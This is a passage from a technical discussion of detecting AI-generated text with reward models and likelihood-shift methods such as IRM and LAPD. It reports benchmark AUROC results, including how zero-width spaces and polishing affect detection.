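If AI text scores high because fine-tuning favours text that people prefer, an ordinary reward model should detect it too. Lee, Tack and Shin proposed this in 2024, before IRM and LAPD. They started with a reward model of about 500 million parameters from OpenAssistant, an open project that collected human ratings. Without further training, it gave higher scores to AI text than to human text in several subject areas. For text by GPT-4, its AUROC was 92.8% on stories but averaged only 79.0% over stories, news and biomedical text.

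To improve detection, they then trained the model to score ChatGPT's answers above human answers to the same questions, with a penalty that kept its scores on its original training data from changing much. They also had Llama 3 70B rephrase half of each human answer and trained the model to rank these mixed texts between the human and ChatGPT answers. The average AUROC rose to 97.9%.

This training weakens the link between the reward model's scores and human preferences, because the model learns from its labels to score AI text highly whether or not a person would prefer it. The model before this training is better evidence about preferences, and Lee and colleagues found that other reward models without this training also favoured AI-written stories.

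Liu and colleagues tested reward models on DetectRL with much less success. The untrained OpenAssistant model had an AUROC of 73.08% across subject areas. Two newer reward models, built on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, had done well on a benchmark of human preference judgements, but their AUROCs here were 51.07% and 45.47%, no better than guessing. IRM with Llama 3.2 1B reached 97.97% on the same task.

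The log-ratio therefore mostly picks up something other than what these reward models measure. V may carry most of the signal, or R/β may contain habits of the fine-tuned model that no labeller asked for. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the reward models, because developers train them to judge answers to a given prompt and a detector normally has only the text.

### The same score under two theories

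IRM and the raw likelihood shift are the same calculation, interpreted in two ways. Liu and colleagues extend their single-reward interpretation to models with several rounds of alignment. Each round has its own implicit reward, and these rewards add up to the likelihood shift, as the terms do in the two-term account. The total can therefore be calculated without the intermediate models.

On DetectRL, IRM with Llama 3.2 1B had an AUROC of 97.24% across AI models and 97.97% across subject areas. Wu and colleagues' raw shift with Llama 2 7B had 93.13% and 96.19%. These differences are due to the models and test samples, not the theories.

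Like LAPD, IRM depends heavily on the models it uses. Liu and colleagues, who presented it at NeurIPS 2025, report an overall score of 91.77%, again the average of AUROC and F1. With other model families, the score ranged from 69.69% for Qwen2.5 1.5B to 91.08% for Llama 3.2 3B, and larger or newer models were often no better. With the Gemma 2 2B pair, IRM scored 77.05%, just below Binoculars at 77.81%. It is unclear why IRM would work so much better with one family than another if the shift mainly measured preferences that most developers share.

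Text length may be part of the reason, because IRM adds up the shift over all tokens. Liu and colleagues found that its best threshold changed almost linearly with the number of words. With the Gemma pair the threshold also fluctuated irregularly, and a threshold chosen at one length often worked badly at another. Standardisation in LAPD is meant to reduce this problem.

Some changes to a text affect the shift although they shouldn't affect either term. On RAID, another of the benchmarks, Wu and colleagues tested AI texts with invisible characters called zero-width spaces. The raw shift's AUROC fell from 78.06% to 36.93%, so the altered AI texts tended to score lower than human ones. The spaces don't change the words or layout a reader sees, how well the text follows instructions, or the values it expresses. They do change how the text divides into tokens, so both models have to score sequences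 that neither normally writes. LAPD's AUROC fell less, from 89.96% to 81.10%.

The results for polished text give more support to a style interpretation. IRM's AUROC fell to 85.36% when AI models had polished the human texts, compared with 94.39% when a paraphrasing model had reworded them and 95.54% when they had been translated into another language and back. The detector scored the polished versions as more like AI writing. This fits an instruction term that covers tone and format, but it fits a preference term equally well if labellers like polished prose.

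Detection confirms that fine-tuning moves different companies' models towards text with common features, and that the shift measures some of those features. It can't confirm the division into V and R/β, because a given text gets the same score however the total is split. If the developer had saved the SFT model, a detection experiment could separate the two stages by scoring the same human and AI texts with log π1 − log π0 and with log π2 − log π1, then comparing the two AUROCs. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran this test.
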